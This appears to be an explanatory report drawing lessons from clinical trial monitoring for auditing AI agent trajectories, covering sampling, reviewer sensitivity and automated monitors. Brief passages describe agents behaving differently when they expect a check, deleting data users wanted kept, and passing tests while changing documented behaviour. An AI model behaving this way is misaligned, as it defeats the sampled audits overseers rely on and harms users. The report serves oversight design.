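# How much of an AI agent's trajectory to audit, and which steps: lessons from clinical trial monitoring

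## From checking every trial record to checking by risk, and how this applies to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, opening files and calling other software, using the results to choose its next action. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, actions, tool calls and the results it saw. To audit a trajectory, a person reads some or all of it and judges whether the agent did its work properly. Reading all of a long trajectory is impractical, so anyone who operates agents has to decide how much to read and which parts.

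Clinical research has faced a similar decision. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, and its result depends on many values that hospital staff copy from patients' files into research forms. For decades, trial organisers sent people to compare every copied value with the file. Regulators now encourage organisers to focus on the values that matter most and sample the rest, and several research groups have measured what went unnoticed as a result.

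### What a trial records and who checks it

Every trial follows a protocol, a written plan that fixes what the staff will do and record. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover, including who may enter the trial, who obtains consent, how the investigators define and assess harms, and the exact measurement and time point for each outcome. The protocol should also give the frequency and procedures of monitoring, or explain why there will be no monitoring.

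The participating hospitals and clinics are the trial's sites. Staff at a site treat the patients, keep ordinary medical notes, and enter the values the protocol requires on a paper or electronic case report form. They send the form to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The source records are the notes, laboratory results and device readings that these values come from. Source data verification (SDV) means comparing the values on the form with the source records.

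*Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks* (Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues, 2013) describes the traditional arrangement, in which a monitor travels to the site and compares the trial forms with the files there. Suppose a nurse wrote a systolic blood pressure of 148 in the patient's file and a coordinator typed 184 into the trial form. The monitor spots the mismatch and the site corrects the form. But if the nurse misread the instrument, the file and the form agree, and the monitor won't catch the error.

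### What the checking costs

*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a 2024 literature review by Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, repeats two widely cited figures, that SDV takes 46% of monitors' on-site time and that it accounts for 25 to 40% of the cost of a trial. The 46% comes from a single article that C. Breslauer published in the periodical *Monitor* in 2006. For the cost range, the review cites the same article, a 1999 workshop report from the US Institute of Medicine, a 2009 survey of Swedish pharmaceutical companies and a 2016 literature review by Olsen and colleagues.

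These numbers are old and inconsistent. *The changing face of clinical trials* summarises a 2017 cancer congress talk in which a Roche study manager put *all* monitoring at about a third of a trial's operating budget. If that is right, SDV alone cannot take 40%. If SDV takes 46% of monitoring time, and cost is proportional to time, it takes about 15% of the budget. Duke University's *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations* (2019), which summarises a workshop held with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives roughly 25% for phase 3 trials, the large late-stage ones. A share between 15 and 25% seems a safer guess than the top of the published range, but it is still a rough estimate.

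*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) estimates the cost of checking one outcome, survival, for 533 patients at 75 sites. At an assumed two hours per patient, the checking would have taken 1,066 hours and cost about £21,400. Matching the patients against national death records from a central office cost about £2,000. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports recorded hours from one academic trial unit, where monitors on 33 projects worked 4,320 hours and produced 2,401 findings, or close to two hours and US$166 per finding. The true cost per finding may be lower, since the count leaves out some problems that monitors resolved on the spot.

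### Why full checking became the norm, and how regulators left it

Hamidi and colleagues trace the first reported use of SDV to 1746. Copying data out of medical records by hand produces more errors than any other stage of data processing, so checking the copied data against the records ought to help. A sponsor that had checked everything could also tell a regulator so. Monitoring varied a good deal among the multicentre trials that the National Institutes of Health funded until investigators found fraud in the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, a US group that ran breast cancer trials. The National Institutes of Health then tightened its monitoring requirements.

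The practice persisted partly out of commercial habit. According to Duke University, sponsors and the contractors who run trials for them used the amount of source data verification to quantify work, evaluate sites and price bids. Hamidi and colleagues argue that comparing every value with its source does not ensure the values are correct, because the person comparing them also makes mistakes.

Regulators turned to risk-based monitoring in 2013, when the FDA issued guidance on it and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a similar paper. This approach concentrates checks on the data, sites and processes where an error would matter most. Critical data are those that bear on patients' safety and rights or on the trial's main result. One motive for the change was cost and another was statistical. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* argues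 that random errors hardly bias the result of a large enough randomised trial. A typing error is as likely to affect a patient in one treatment group as in the other, so such errors add noise without favouring either group. Errors that consistently favour one group are the dangerous ones, and line-by-line comparison is an expensive way to look for them.

The international guideline on good clinical practice, E6, later changed in the same direction. Regulators and industry associations write it jointly through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and it dates from 1996. Its second revision, E6(R2), added risk-based quality management in November 2016. The third revision, EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), goes further and tells sponsors to set the extent of monitoring by the risks they have identified. It allows monitors to check a sample of the reported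 data against source records, and the sample size may change with earlier findings. Monitors must still confirm that the data the monitoring plan ranks as more critical match the source records. The guideline also allows central monitoring, a remote review of accumulated data for problems, to replace some site visits or be used alone.

The legal force of this text depends on the country:

- In the European Union the principles and Annex 1 took effect on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Annex 2, on less conventional designs such as decentralised trials, follows on 15 January 2027.
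- In the United States the text is a recommendation. FDA's *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice; International Council for Harmonisation; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2025) states that it binds neither the agency nor the public.
- In the United Kingdom the principles have been law since 28 April 2026. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*, from the British medicines regulator, explains that the law does not incorporate the whole guideline, although sponsors must have regard to the annexes. The passage on sampling sits in Annex 1. A British sponsor is therefore legally bound to proportionate checking, and has guidance, which it may depart from with good reason, on how sampling fits in.
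- Canada has applied Annex 2 since 4 November 2026, as Clinical Leader's *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data* reported this December. The American and British regulators had by then announced no date for it.

Practice changed more slowly than the rules. Duke University reports that by 2019 only one of 18 companies in an industry survey still required full SDV, but staff can continue doing it after their company drops the requirement. Hamidi and colleagues cite adoption rates before the COVID-19 pandemic of 20% for reduced SDV and 16% for central monitoring. A 2026 trial of an added psychosomatic treatment for muscle and joint pain illustrates today's compromise. Its protocol, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, has monitors verify every value on consent, eligibility, randomisation, the primary endpoints and adverse events, and 20% of everything else.

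### Trajectories, steps and why nobody reads them all

An agent's record looks easier to check than a hospital file, since software can log each action as it happens. The unit of review is the step, meaning one action by the agent and its result, such as a command and its output. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides trajectories in almost the same way. It pairs each tool call with its result, but also treats each paragraph of the agent's replies as a unit of evidence.

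Checking every step an agent takes is difficult because there are so many of them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long-running agents and describes tasks that span hours. It also reports that the length of task models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, has grown roughly exponentially over recent generations. The number of steps in a task of a given length depends heavily on the software around the model. As an example, at one minute per step, one person would need five hours to read a run of 300 steps. A team with twenty such runs a day would need a hundred hours of reading time daily.

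Checking only the finished product has limits, as test cases built by Sun and colleagues show. They changed documented behaviour in software projects and kept the changes that left the existing tests passing. In one example, the documentation calls for an exact match, but the altered program scores answers by similarity of meaning. All tests still pass, even though the score now measures something different. In another example, an agent tidying up at the end of a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep.

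So people read only some of the steps. The review budget is the human time available for reading steps in a given period. Coverage, *c*, is the share of steps that a person reads. Reviewer sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that a reviewer who reads a faulty step recognises the fault. Reviewers who choose steps at random can expect to find a share *cs* of all faults. If a fraction *p* of steps was initially faulty and someone repairs every fault found, the share of steps still wrong after all checking, called the residual error rate, is *p*(1 − *cs*).

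In an invented example, 2% of an agent's steps are faulty, and reviewers read a random 5% of the steps and catch 80% of the faults in them. They find 4% of all the faults, and correcting those lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.92%. Light random review therefore removes very few faults, but it can measure how often the agent goes wrong.

To fix more in the same hours, reviewers have to choose which steps to read. They can use an automated monitor, a program or model that scores every step or trajectory and flags some for human reading. Any selection leaves some steps unread, so a careful reviewer also checks a baseline sample, drawn at random from the steps that no rule or monitor selected, to find out what the selection misses. To turn this sample into an estimate for all steps, the reviewer needs to know each step's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being drawn.

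### The comparison, and where it strains

The table matches the parts of trial monitoring with the parts of an agent audit. This matching is the report's own analogy, and neither field has established it as a finding. A number measured in hospitals is not an estimate for agents, even when both appear in the same row.

| In a clinical trial | For an AI agent | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
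| Site | Deployment: an agent set up for one job, with its tools and permissions | Local conditions produce local errors |
| Patient | Trajectory | One case with many entries |
| Data value on the form | Step | The smallest unit a checker judges |
| Source record | Real state of the files, databases or accounts | What the entry has to agree with |
| Central monitoring | Automated monitor | Covers everything from a distance and directs people to what deserves a look |
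| Audit after the trial | Independent second reading of a sample | Tests the checkers as well as the work |

The row on source records implies that a reviewer who reads only the trajectory is like a monitor who reads the form and never opens the patient's file. Tool results are closer to the facts than the agent's own summary, but the reviewer can only know whether a file still exists by looking for it. The reviewer also has to look before later steps change the files. EMA requires that changes to a source record be traceable and leave the original entry visible. A working directory doesn't guarantee either, so the state after step 40 may be gone by step 300 unless someone kept a copy.

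For the last row, the British government's guidance *Oversight and monitoring activities* describes trial audits as sample-based checks, done during or after the trial, in which the auditor assesses how well the monitoring worked. A second reader does the same for an agent audit by going over steps that a first reader has passed.

The analogy with clinical trials is weak in three places. First, an agent's steps depend on one another. A mistyped blood pressure for one patient doesn't affect the next patient's reading, and a large trial averages over many such errors. An agent that misreads a date format at step 12 may select the wrong records at step 40 and report a wrong total at step 290, and no averaging reduces the error. Step 12 is the origin of the error, where it enters the run, and step 290 is the symptom, where it becomes visible. A reviewer who samples step 150 may find a sensible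 action taken on bad inputs. A reviewer therefore usually learns less about the agent from fifteen steps of a single trajectory than from fifteen steps drawn from fifteen trajectories.

Some agent actions also cannot be corrected afterward. SDV mostly repairs records. The monitor finds the 184, the site changes it to 148, and the analysis uses the corrected value. But when an agent has deleted the only copy of a dataset or sent a payment, a reviewer who finds the step the next morning learns something about the agent but cannot recover the data or the money. Similarly, correcting a form cannot undo the treatment of an ineligible patient who has already swallowed a drug, so trials screen patients before treatment starts. This screening is a closer parallel than SDV for irreversible agent steps, which need a check before the action that later sampling cannot replace.

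An agent may also behave differently where it expects no check. A sampled audit is reliable only if the unread steps resemble the read ones. Ordinary copying errors in a trial meet this condition well enough, because a tired coordinator mistypes regardless of which forms the monitor will open. Fraud does not, and the breast cancer case shows that trials were never fully protected against it. The concern is broader with an agent, because any sign of a check in its instructions or surroundings could change its behaviour across a whole class of runs. The error rate measured on checked runs would then underestimate the rate in unchecked ones. For random allocation in trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise keeping details that would make the sequence predictable in a separate document, away from the staff who enrol patients. An auditor can do something similar by drawing the sample after the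 run has ended, using a rule the agent cannot access. The agent may still have learned that someone reads *some* of its runs, but it cannot tell which.

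## What clinical trials lost and kept when they checked less

A sponsor that stops checking every value sees the savings immediately but can't easily tell what it loses, because nobody looks at the values it skips. To find out, researchers have to check those values at least once and compare the results, as several groups have done. They found that less checking rarely changed a trial's main result. But there are signs that serious harms went unreported more often with less checking, and in one cancer trial full checking changed the treatment's apparent effect on tumours.

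### Equal results for less than half the effort

Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues report the strongest evidence in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017). Their German-led study, ADAMON, covered eleven academic trials on conditions ranging from septic shock to broken wrists. They randomly assigned 104 sites in those trials to extensive monitoring and 109 to a reduced, risk-adapted version. They assigned whole sites because a monitor who finds a problem usually retrains the staff, which affects every patient there.

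Under extensive monitoring, monitors confirmed that each patient existed, checked every consent form and compared all the data with the source records. They visited at least once a year. The risk-adapted schedule depended on the risk of the trial and, in trials of intermediate risk, on how well the site was doing:

| | Intermediate risk, site with noticeable problems | Intermediate risk, site without noticeable problems | Low risk |
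|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | After the first one or two patients | After the first one or two patients | No early visit |
| Further visits | Usually at least three a year | Usually at least one a year | One visit to each site |
| Patient's existence and consent | Every patient | Every patient | Every patient recruited so far |
| Other key data | At least 50% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients |
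| All remaining data | One patient, checked completely | One patient, checked completely | None |

Key data are the data that the team defined as critical for each trial. The complete check of one patient was meant to reveal systematic errors. Monitors judged whether a site had noticeable problems after the first visit and then every year. A problem in the central data could trigger an extra visit. A trial counted as low risk if its treatment was no riskier than standard care, it had no other risk indicators, and its procedures and main outcome were simple. Brosteanu and colleagues left out high-risk trials, for which their scheme prescribes nearly full monitoring anyway.

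Independent auditors, usually in pairs, then reviewed the patients' files without knowing which kind of monitoring a site had received. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, outcome measurement, and the reporting of serious adverse events. A serious adverse event is a harm such as a death or a hospital admission, whether or not the treatment caused it. The auditors counted only violations that remained when they arrived, not those that a monitor had spotted and the site had repaired. The outcome is therefore a residual error rate, with the patient as the unit.

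Some sites never recruited anyone and the auditors skipped some very small ones, so the results cover 1,618 patients at 156 sites. The auditors found at least one major violation in 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and in 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site as risk-adapted monitoring, and 5.2 times as many hours in the low-risk trials.

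The five-point gap doesn't show that checking less improved anything, because the two groups drew on the trials in different proportions, and the share of patients with a violation ranged from 18% in the best trial to 99% in the worst. One trial with relatively few violations supplied 212 of the 863 patients in the risk-adapted group but only 107 of the 755 in the extensive group. Brosteanu and colleagues therefore compared sites within each trial. They measured the difference on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds), where positive values would mean more violations under reduced monitoring. The difference was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.39.

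Sponsors also learned nearly as much from reduced monitoring about how often problems occurred. Monitors reported problems in 62.0% of the 735 patients they fully covered under extensive monitoring, and in 64.1% of the 306 they fully covered under the reduced schedule. Checking a sample of patients was enough to measure the rate of problems, though problems in the other patients went undiscovered.

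### What the non-inferiority margin leaves open

No study can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers who want to replace an expensive method with a cheaper one decide in advance how much worse the results could be and still be acceptable. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. If the whole confidence interval for the difference between the methods lies on the acceptable side of the margin, they call the cheaper method non-inferior.

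Reduced monitoring passed in ADAMON because the interval ended at 0.33 on the logit scale, below the margin of 0.60. Brosteanu and colleagues chose that margin expecting major violations to be rare, so that 0.60 would mean a rise from 7% of patients to 12%. But violations turned out to be very common, and the same logit difference covers more percentage points in the middle of the range than near zero. From 64%, it means a rise to about 76%. Few people would have agreed beforehand to call a method "not inferior" if it might leave 12 more patients in every hundred with a major violation.

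The actual result is tighter than that. According to Brosteanu and colleagues, the interval rules out a benefit of extensive monitoring larger than 8.2 percentage points. This limit is largest when about half of all patients have a violation. At a base rate of 5%, the limit is 1.8 points, but a rise from 5% to 6.8% would still be an increase of more than a third.

Whether a possible loss of eight patients in a hundred is acceptable depends on what happened to them, which the main outcome doesn't record. A patient with a wrongly dated signature counts the same as one with an unreported hospital admission. Problems with signature dates made up 180 of the 292 consent findings, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had entered a trial without knowing it.

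### Serious adverse events that stayed unreported

ADAMON gives some reason to worry about the reporting of serious adverse events. The auditors found 290 events that a site had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 23 of 128 such events (18%) were still unreported at the audit, compared with 50 of 162 (31%) under risk-adapted monitoring.

The main outcome couldn't detect this because it treats late and missing reports alike. The share of patients with any fault in this area was almost identical, at 18.4% under extensive monitoring and 18.1% under reduced monitoring. Brosteanu and colleagues think that monitoring turned some missing reports into late ones. This is plausible, because a monitor who reads a patient's whole file comes across hospital admissions that the site never reported, and the site then reports them. Reading only a fifth of the files will turn up fewer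 of these admissions.

However, this comparison pools events from different trials and sites without the adjustment that removed the misleading five-point gap in the main outcome. A simple test that treats all 290 events as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01, which overstates the certainty because several events can come from one patient or one careless site. The denominators also include only the events that went wrong, so they don't give the share of all serious adverse events that sites failed to report. This is weak evidence of a loss, but the loss would be serious, and it fits what monitors do when they read a file.

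After the cancer trial with 533 patients closed to recruitment, monitors compared the important data for every patient with the hospital records and built a second database. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* reports that the number of serious adverse events differed between the two databases for 53 patients. The second database included 36 events that the trial had not recorded, but lacked 29 that it had. So full reading finds unreported harms, but it doesn't produce a complete list of them.

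### Two randomised studies with less comfortable results

ADAMON has a French counterpart, OPTIMON, with a less favourable result. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) describes its design. The researchers randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies to full on-site monitoring or to a plan that was stricter for riskier studies. They could analyse 759 participants at 68 sites, less than half as many people as in ADAMON. After monitoring, 40% of participants in the risk-based group still had a major fault, against 34% in the fully monitored group. The estimated relative difference was 8% in favour of full monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. This limit exceeded the researchers' margin of 11%, so they could not show non-inferiority. They didn't show that reduced monitoring was worse either, because the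 study was too small to settle the question.

The results for individual areas are more informative than the total. Major eligibility faults, such as enrolling a patient who didn't qualify, affected 12% of participants under risk-based monitoring and 6% under full monitoring. Major consent faults were less common under risk-based monitoring, at 7% compared with 10%. A likely reason, which Klatte mentions, is that staff in the risk-based group checked signatures remotely, using a modified consent form and a procedure designed for the purpose. This targeted check seems to have worked at least as well as a visiting monitor who looked at everything. Eligibility faults may have been more common because visiting monitors had less time to check for them.

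Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, the summary of a 2021 review of eight studies, combines ADAMON and OPTIMON. The pooled risk ratio for patients with a major fault is 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33, where values above 1 favour full monitoring. Cochrane concludes with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is not inferior. That is a generous reading, because the interval still allows for a third more patients with a major fault under risk-based monitoring. Most of the support for the conclusion comes from ADAMON.

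A third randomised study varied only one part of the monitoring, a yearly visit from an outside monitor. It was a substudy of START, an HIV treatment trial, and covered 4,371 adults at 196 sites in 34 countries. Every site had central monitoring and regular checks by its own staff, and some sites, chosen at random, also had the yearly visit. Monitoring found a major fault for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others, an odds ratio of 1.7 (1.1 to 2.7).

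In START, a higher count indicates better monitoring, because START counted the faults that monitoring found, while ADAMON counted those that remained afterwards. Because sites were assigned at random, both groups probably committed about the same number of faults. If so, the sites without visits found roughly 60% of the faults they would have found with visits. Cochrane reports that none of the missed findings seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results, and Klatte adds that the visits uncovered no fraud and no participant without adequate consent.

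The visits cost an extra $2,035,392, though Cochrane rates the evidence for this figure as very low quality. If about half of the participants were at visited sites, the visits found faults affecting about 57 more of them, at around $36,000 per person. Whether that is too much depends on whether the next fault would have been as harmless as these were. Other studies in the review, including TEMPER, tested whether central data can identify the sites that most need a visit.

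### How many errors remain in the data

The randomised studies count patients with violations, but other researchers have counted wrong values, which are closer to what source data verification is meant to fix.

*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023) compares four large randomised trials, some with classic and some with risk-based monitoring. After the trials ended, checkers compared the data with the source records and counted the remaining discrepancies. The checks covered 1,716,087 values under classic monitoring and 323,174 under risk-based monitoring.

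| Share of values still wrong | Classic monitoring | Risk-based monitoring | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.37% | 0.40% | below 0.01 |
| Major efficacy data | 0.28% | 0.15% | below 0.0001 |
| Major safety data | 0.67% | 0.49% | 0.15 |

Advocates of risk-based monitoring would predict this pattern. If monitors spend less time on unimportant values, those get slightly worse, by three errors in ten thousand overall, and the important ones improve. The difference for safety data could easily be chance. More importantly, nobody randomly assigned these trials to a monitoring method. One trial may have had better staff, simpler forms or a more careful sponsor than another, and with just over two million values, even a trivial difference of that sort becomes statistically significant. The figures show that a risk-based trial can end up with very clean critical data, but not that the monitoring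 was the reason.

A French study called MONITORING avoided this problem by applying both methods to the same forms. Monitors checked the forms of 126 participants in six trials, once in full and once for critical data only. Klatte reports that after routine data cleaning, 1.47% of all values differed between the two databases, as did 0.78% of the critical values. Monitors had checked the critical values both times, so skipped checks can't explain the 0.78%. The study also treated the fully checked version as free of errors, which it probably wasn't. Checking less also shifted some of the work to data managers, who had to send the sites more queries.

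The most extreme reduction is to verify nothing. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on I-SPY COVID, which tested eleven treatments in 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19. The trial ran without any source data verification because monitors couldn't visit hospitals during the pandemic. After the treatment arms had closed, a federal funder insisted on verification, and monitors checked 340,532 data fields in the records of 333 patients.

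The monitors' checks led to changes in 1,234 fields, or 0.36%. No patient's type of outcome (recovery, death or neither) changed. Nine patients' recovery dates changed, typically by two days and at most by seven. The monitors also found two adverse events missing from the trial's data, a mild heart attack and a gastrointestinal bleed classified as serious. The investigators attributed neither to a study drug. No conclusion about any treatment changed. The checks took 61,073 hours of work and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each field changed.

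That price would be hard to defend, but the result is less general than it looks. The sites and monitors chose which patients to check, so the 0.36% is not a random-sample estimate for the other 778, and a site could have offered its tidiest files to look good. The trial was also designed to detect large benefits, and it found none. Ten of the eleven arms closed because the drug had too little chance of showing one, and moving a few recovery dates by two days was unlikely to reverse that. A trial with a borderline result would have been a harder test. However, the 0.36% may overstate what the check achieved, because sites were still cleaning their data during those months and Abbasi and colleagues could not separate most of those corrections from the monitors' own.

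### Which errors change a result

A low error rate doesn't by itself show that a trial's results are reliable, because a trial can tolerate many errors of one type and very few of another. Few studies have tested directly whether errors changed the results. Of the sixteen quantitative studies that Hamidi and colleagues reviewed, nine considered whether verification affected a trial's results, and only four of those compared the analysis before and after correcting the errors. The other five relied on arguments, for example that the errors were too few to matter or fell evenly on both treatment groups.

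The cancer trial is the most useful case because the same analysis can be run on both of its databases. The table gives hazard ratios for survival and progression, and odds ratios for tumour response. Hazard ratios compare how quickly events occurred in the two groups. For both kinds of ratio, values above 1 favour the new treatment.

| Outcome | Where the databases differed | Unverified data | Fully verified data |
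|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 13 dates of death; 29 deaths added | 1.18 (0.99 to 1.42) | 1.18 (0.99 to 1.41) |
| Survival without progression | Times for 132 patients | 1.29 (1.08 to 1.54) | 1.30 (1.09 to 1.54) |
| Tumour response | 62 of 460 shared scans; 160 scans present in only one database | 2.45 (1.49 to 4.04) | 1.67 (1.04 to 2.68) |

The survival result didn't change, although 42 patients had a changed or newly added date of death. Most of the changed dates look like typing errors. Two differ by exactly 366 days because someone had entered the wrong year, and those two patients were in different treatment groups. The 29 added deaths were also split almost equally between the groups. Progression times differed for a quarter of all patients, some by more than a year, but the progression result hardly changed because the differences went in both directions and had little to do with which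 treatment a patient received.

Tumour response results, by contrast, changed substantially after verification. A patient counted as a responder if the tumours disappeared or the sum of their diameters shrank by at least 30%. In the unverified data, 26 of 266 control patients and 56 of 267 patients on the new treatment responded. In the verified data, the numbers were 33 and 51. The odds ratio was (56/211)/(26/240) = 2.45 before verification and (51/216)/(33/233) = 1.67 after it. A net change of seven control patients and five patients on the new treatment was enough to remove a good part of the apparent effect, though both versions still favour the new treatment.

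This outcome was fragile partly because it depends on judgement. The reviewers disagreed about 13.5% of the scans that appear in both databases, nearly always by one category, and near the 30% threshold one category can turn a non-responder into a responder. The outcome also depends on which scans are present. Verification added 125 scans that the trial's own database lacked and missed 35 that it contained. Since an analyst uses each patient's *best* result, a single extra scan can change the patient's classification. There were also few responders, so each one had a large effect on the result, whereas the survival analysis was based on nearly 500 deaths.

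The verified odds ratio may not be the correct one. The monitors may have known less about reading scans than the clinicians did, and a clinician who did not know the patients' treatment had already reviewed the originals during the trial. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* suggests two cheaper protections that don't involve comparing every typed value with a file: a system that tracks which scans should have arrived, and an independent committee that judges the scans without knowing the treatment.

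Across these studies, scattered copying errors rarely made a difference, even when there were many, but missing entries and disputed judgements sometimes did. This distinction helps to explain ADAMON's results. Its auditors recorded 227 cases in which staff ignored a rule for adjusting treatment, 166 in which staff took the measurement that the rule depended on late or not at all, and 95 in which the outcome itself was missing. In such cases the form may match the patient's file exactly, because the fault lies in what staff did or failed to do.

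Few findings in routine monitoring reports concern wrong data values. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* breaks down 2,961 findings from 43 studies in Basel. The Basel team classed 46.2% as administrative, such as a missing CV, and 49.1% as related to patients' rights, mainly consent forms signed or dated incorrectly. Only 1.1% concerned patients' safety, and three findings led to a changed data value. The monitors generally liked the risk-based approach but feared they would miss systematic errors with so few visits.

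### Why a small difference does not show that less checking is safe

Reduced checking that does about as well as full checking is good enough only if full checking is good enough.

In the notation introduced earlier, reviewers who read everything leave a share *p*(1 − *s*) of items wrong, and reviewers who read a share *c* leave *p*(1 − *cs*), a difference of *ps*(1 − *c*). This difference is small when reviewer sensitivity *s* is low, even if the second group reads very little. Suppose 10% of items are faulty and the reduced plan covers a fifth of them. If reviewers recognise 80% of the faults they read, full checking leaves 2% of items wrong and reduced checking leaves 8.4%. If they recognise only 10%, the figures are 9% and 9.8%. Researchers could easily miss the second gap and correctly conclude that the methods are equivalent, but only because both leave at least 90% of the faults in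 place.

For monitoring to help, a fault also has to be repairable. Nobody can go back and take a blood count that was due before last month's chemotherapy. In ADAMON, 64% of patients still had a major violation after *extensive* monitoring. If the visits had taught staff to avoid violations, later patients at a site should have had fewer, but Brosteanu and colleagues saw no consistent fall. They also note that some trials responded weakly to what their monitors reported. Monitoring did do some good, since 69% of the consent problems that monitors found were gone by the time of the audit. But for many of the other violations, the two methods may have performed equally because neither could do much.

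A group with no monitoring would help to tell these explanations apart, but none of the three randomised studies had one. Brosteanu and colleagues say they have not shown that on-site monitoring is unnecessary. Hamidi and colleagues found no study that measured the absolute accuracy of source data verification, since every measurement compares one fallible method with another. They argue that a sponsor who cuts verification without knowing its sensitivity cannot know the risk of missing a critical fault.

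The trials that checked less also had other safeguards. ADAMON's reduced schedule kept the consent check for every patient and sent monitors back to sites with problems. START had central monitoring and local checks in both groups. I-SPY COVID replaced verification with several other measures. Staff filled in a short daily checklist about specific complications, some hospitals transferred laboratory results automatically, and a committee of intensive care doctors met for about two hours a week to review deaths and other serious events. At the hospitals that adopted automatic transfer, the share of fields that needed changing fell from 0.37% to 0.29%. A trial that dropped verification without adding such safeguards might have done much worse.

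The evidence therefore supports auditing only a sample of an AI agent's trajectories, under certain conditions. ADAMON suggests that the same reviewers could estimate how often an agent goes wrong about as well from a sample as from reading every trajectory, but the unread trajectories could still contain errors. Reliable logs and automatic tests would have to do what checklists and data transfer did in I-SPY COVID. ADAMON also left out high-risk trials, so it doesn't support light checking of agents that handle payments or delete data. These conclusions rest on analogy, since none of the researchers studied agents.

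Omissions need separate treatment. A trial monitor can discover an unreported hospital admission because it appears in the patient's file. But if an agent never runs a test that it should have run, there is no faulty step for a reviewer to sample, and the formula above leaves out the omission because it counts only faulty items. Even a reviewer who reads all 300 steps may not notice that a necessary step is missing. An auditor can adapt I-SPY COVID's daily checklist by listing the required actions before the run. A program can then search every trajectory for them, including the trajectories that no person will read.

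## How many errors reviewers miss in what they do read

Reviewers who pick steps at random catch a share *cs* of all faults, where *c* is coverage, the share of steps they read, and *s* is sensitivity, the share of faults they recognise in those steps. A team that reads every step at 70% sensitivity therefore still misses 30% of the faults, and it can't lower that figure by reading more steps.

Careful reading also takes time. If a team has *H* hours for *N* steps and spends *t* hours on each step it reads, it covers a share *H*/(*tN*) of the steps. If its sensitivity is *s*, meaning the share of faults it recognises in the steps it reads, it catches *sH*/(*tN*) of all faults. A reviewer who takes twice as long over each step therefore has to more than double their sensitivity to find more faults in the same time. That might be possible for someone who recognises 30% of faults, but not for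 someone who already recognises 70%.

The debate about trial monitoring has mostly concerned coverage, or how much reviewers check. Sensitivity, the share of errors they catch in what they check, is harder to observe because their notes don't record the errors they miss.

### What full checking overlooked

Hamidi and colleagues found no measurement of source data verification against the truth in the 28 articles they kept from 755 records. Twelve of the 28 were opinion pieces and reviews. To calculate a sensitivity, researchers have to count the errors that checkers missed, which requires a correct version of the data. Comparing the data with a second fallible version shows only where the two differ. Either value may then be wrong, and errors that both versions share go undetected. One research group declared full verification its gold standard, but conceded that errors remained in the verified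 data and never calculated a sensitivity. Hamidi and colleagues find it ironic that trials must keep calibration records for every measuring device but not for the people who check the data.

In the cancer trial whose monitors built a second, fully verified database of 533 patients, the monitors checked and passed four patients whom the trial's own data already marked as ineligible. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* reports that three had their CT scan outside the permitted 30 days before joining the trial, and one had a type of cancer that the protocol excluded. Catching none of four is compatible with any sensitivity up to about 60%, so it's a poor estimate of the monitors' sensitivity, but it shows that checking every record doesn't prevent this kind of miss. The trial's researchers suspect that the monitors lacked clinical knowledge, which might explain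 why they missed the cancer type better than why they missed the dates. The researchers add that in an ordinary trial the monitors would have gone back and forth with the hospitals and might eventually have spotted the problem.

Of the 495 CT scans in the trial's own database, the monitors found 93%, missing the 35 mentioned earlier. The trial's database contained only 79% of the scans the monitors found. Death dates could be checked against a better reference, the national death register. The verified dates did not match the register for 53 patients, though for five of these the register had not confirmed a death yet. The register also contained one death that neither database had. For another patient, the verified record listed the patient as still alive but also gave a date of death.

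### Two sensitivities from the same consent forms

ADAMON, the German-led comparison of extensive and reduced monitoring, comes closest to measuring how many errors reviewers miss. Monitors checked consent during the trials, and independent auditors checked it again later. Brosteanu and colleagues could match the two sets of findings only for consent, the one area where the monitors' reports listed problems patient by patient.

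| | Auditors found a problem | Auditors found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors found a problem | 134 | 298 | 432 |
| Monitors found none | 76 | 894 | 970 |
| Total | 210 | 1,192 | 1,402 |

The monitors caught 134 of the 210 problems the auditors found, a sensitivity of 64%. They caught 432 of the 508 problems that anyone found, or 85%.

The 64% is probably too low. The auditors ignored problems that sites had already repaired, so the monitors get no credit for finding them. Brosteanu and colleagues say such repairs explain all 298 cases in which the monitors found a problem and the auditors did not.

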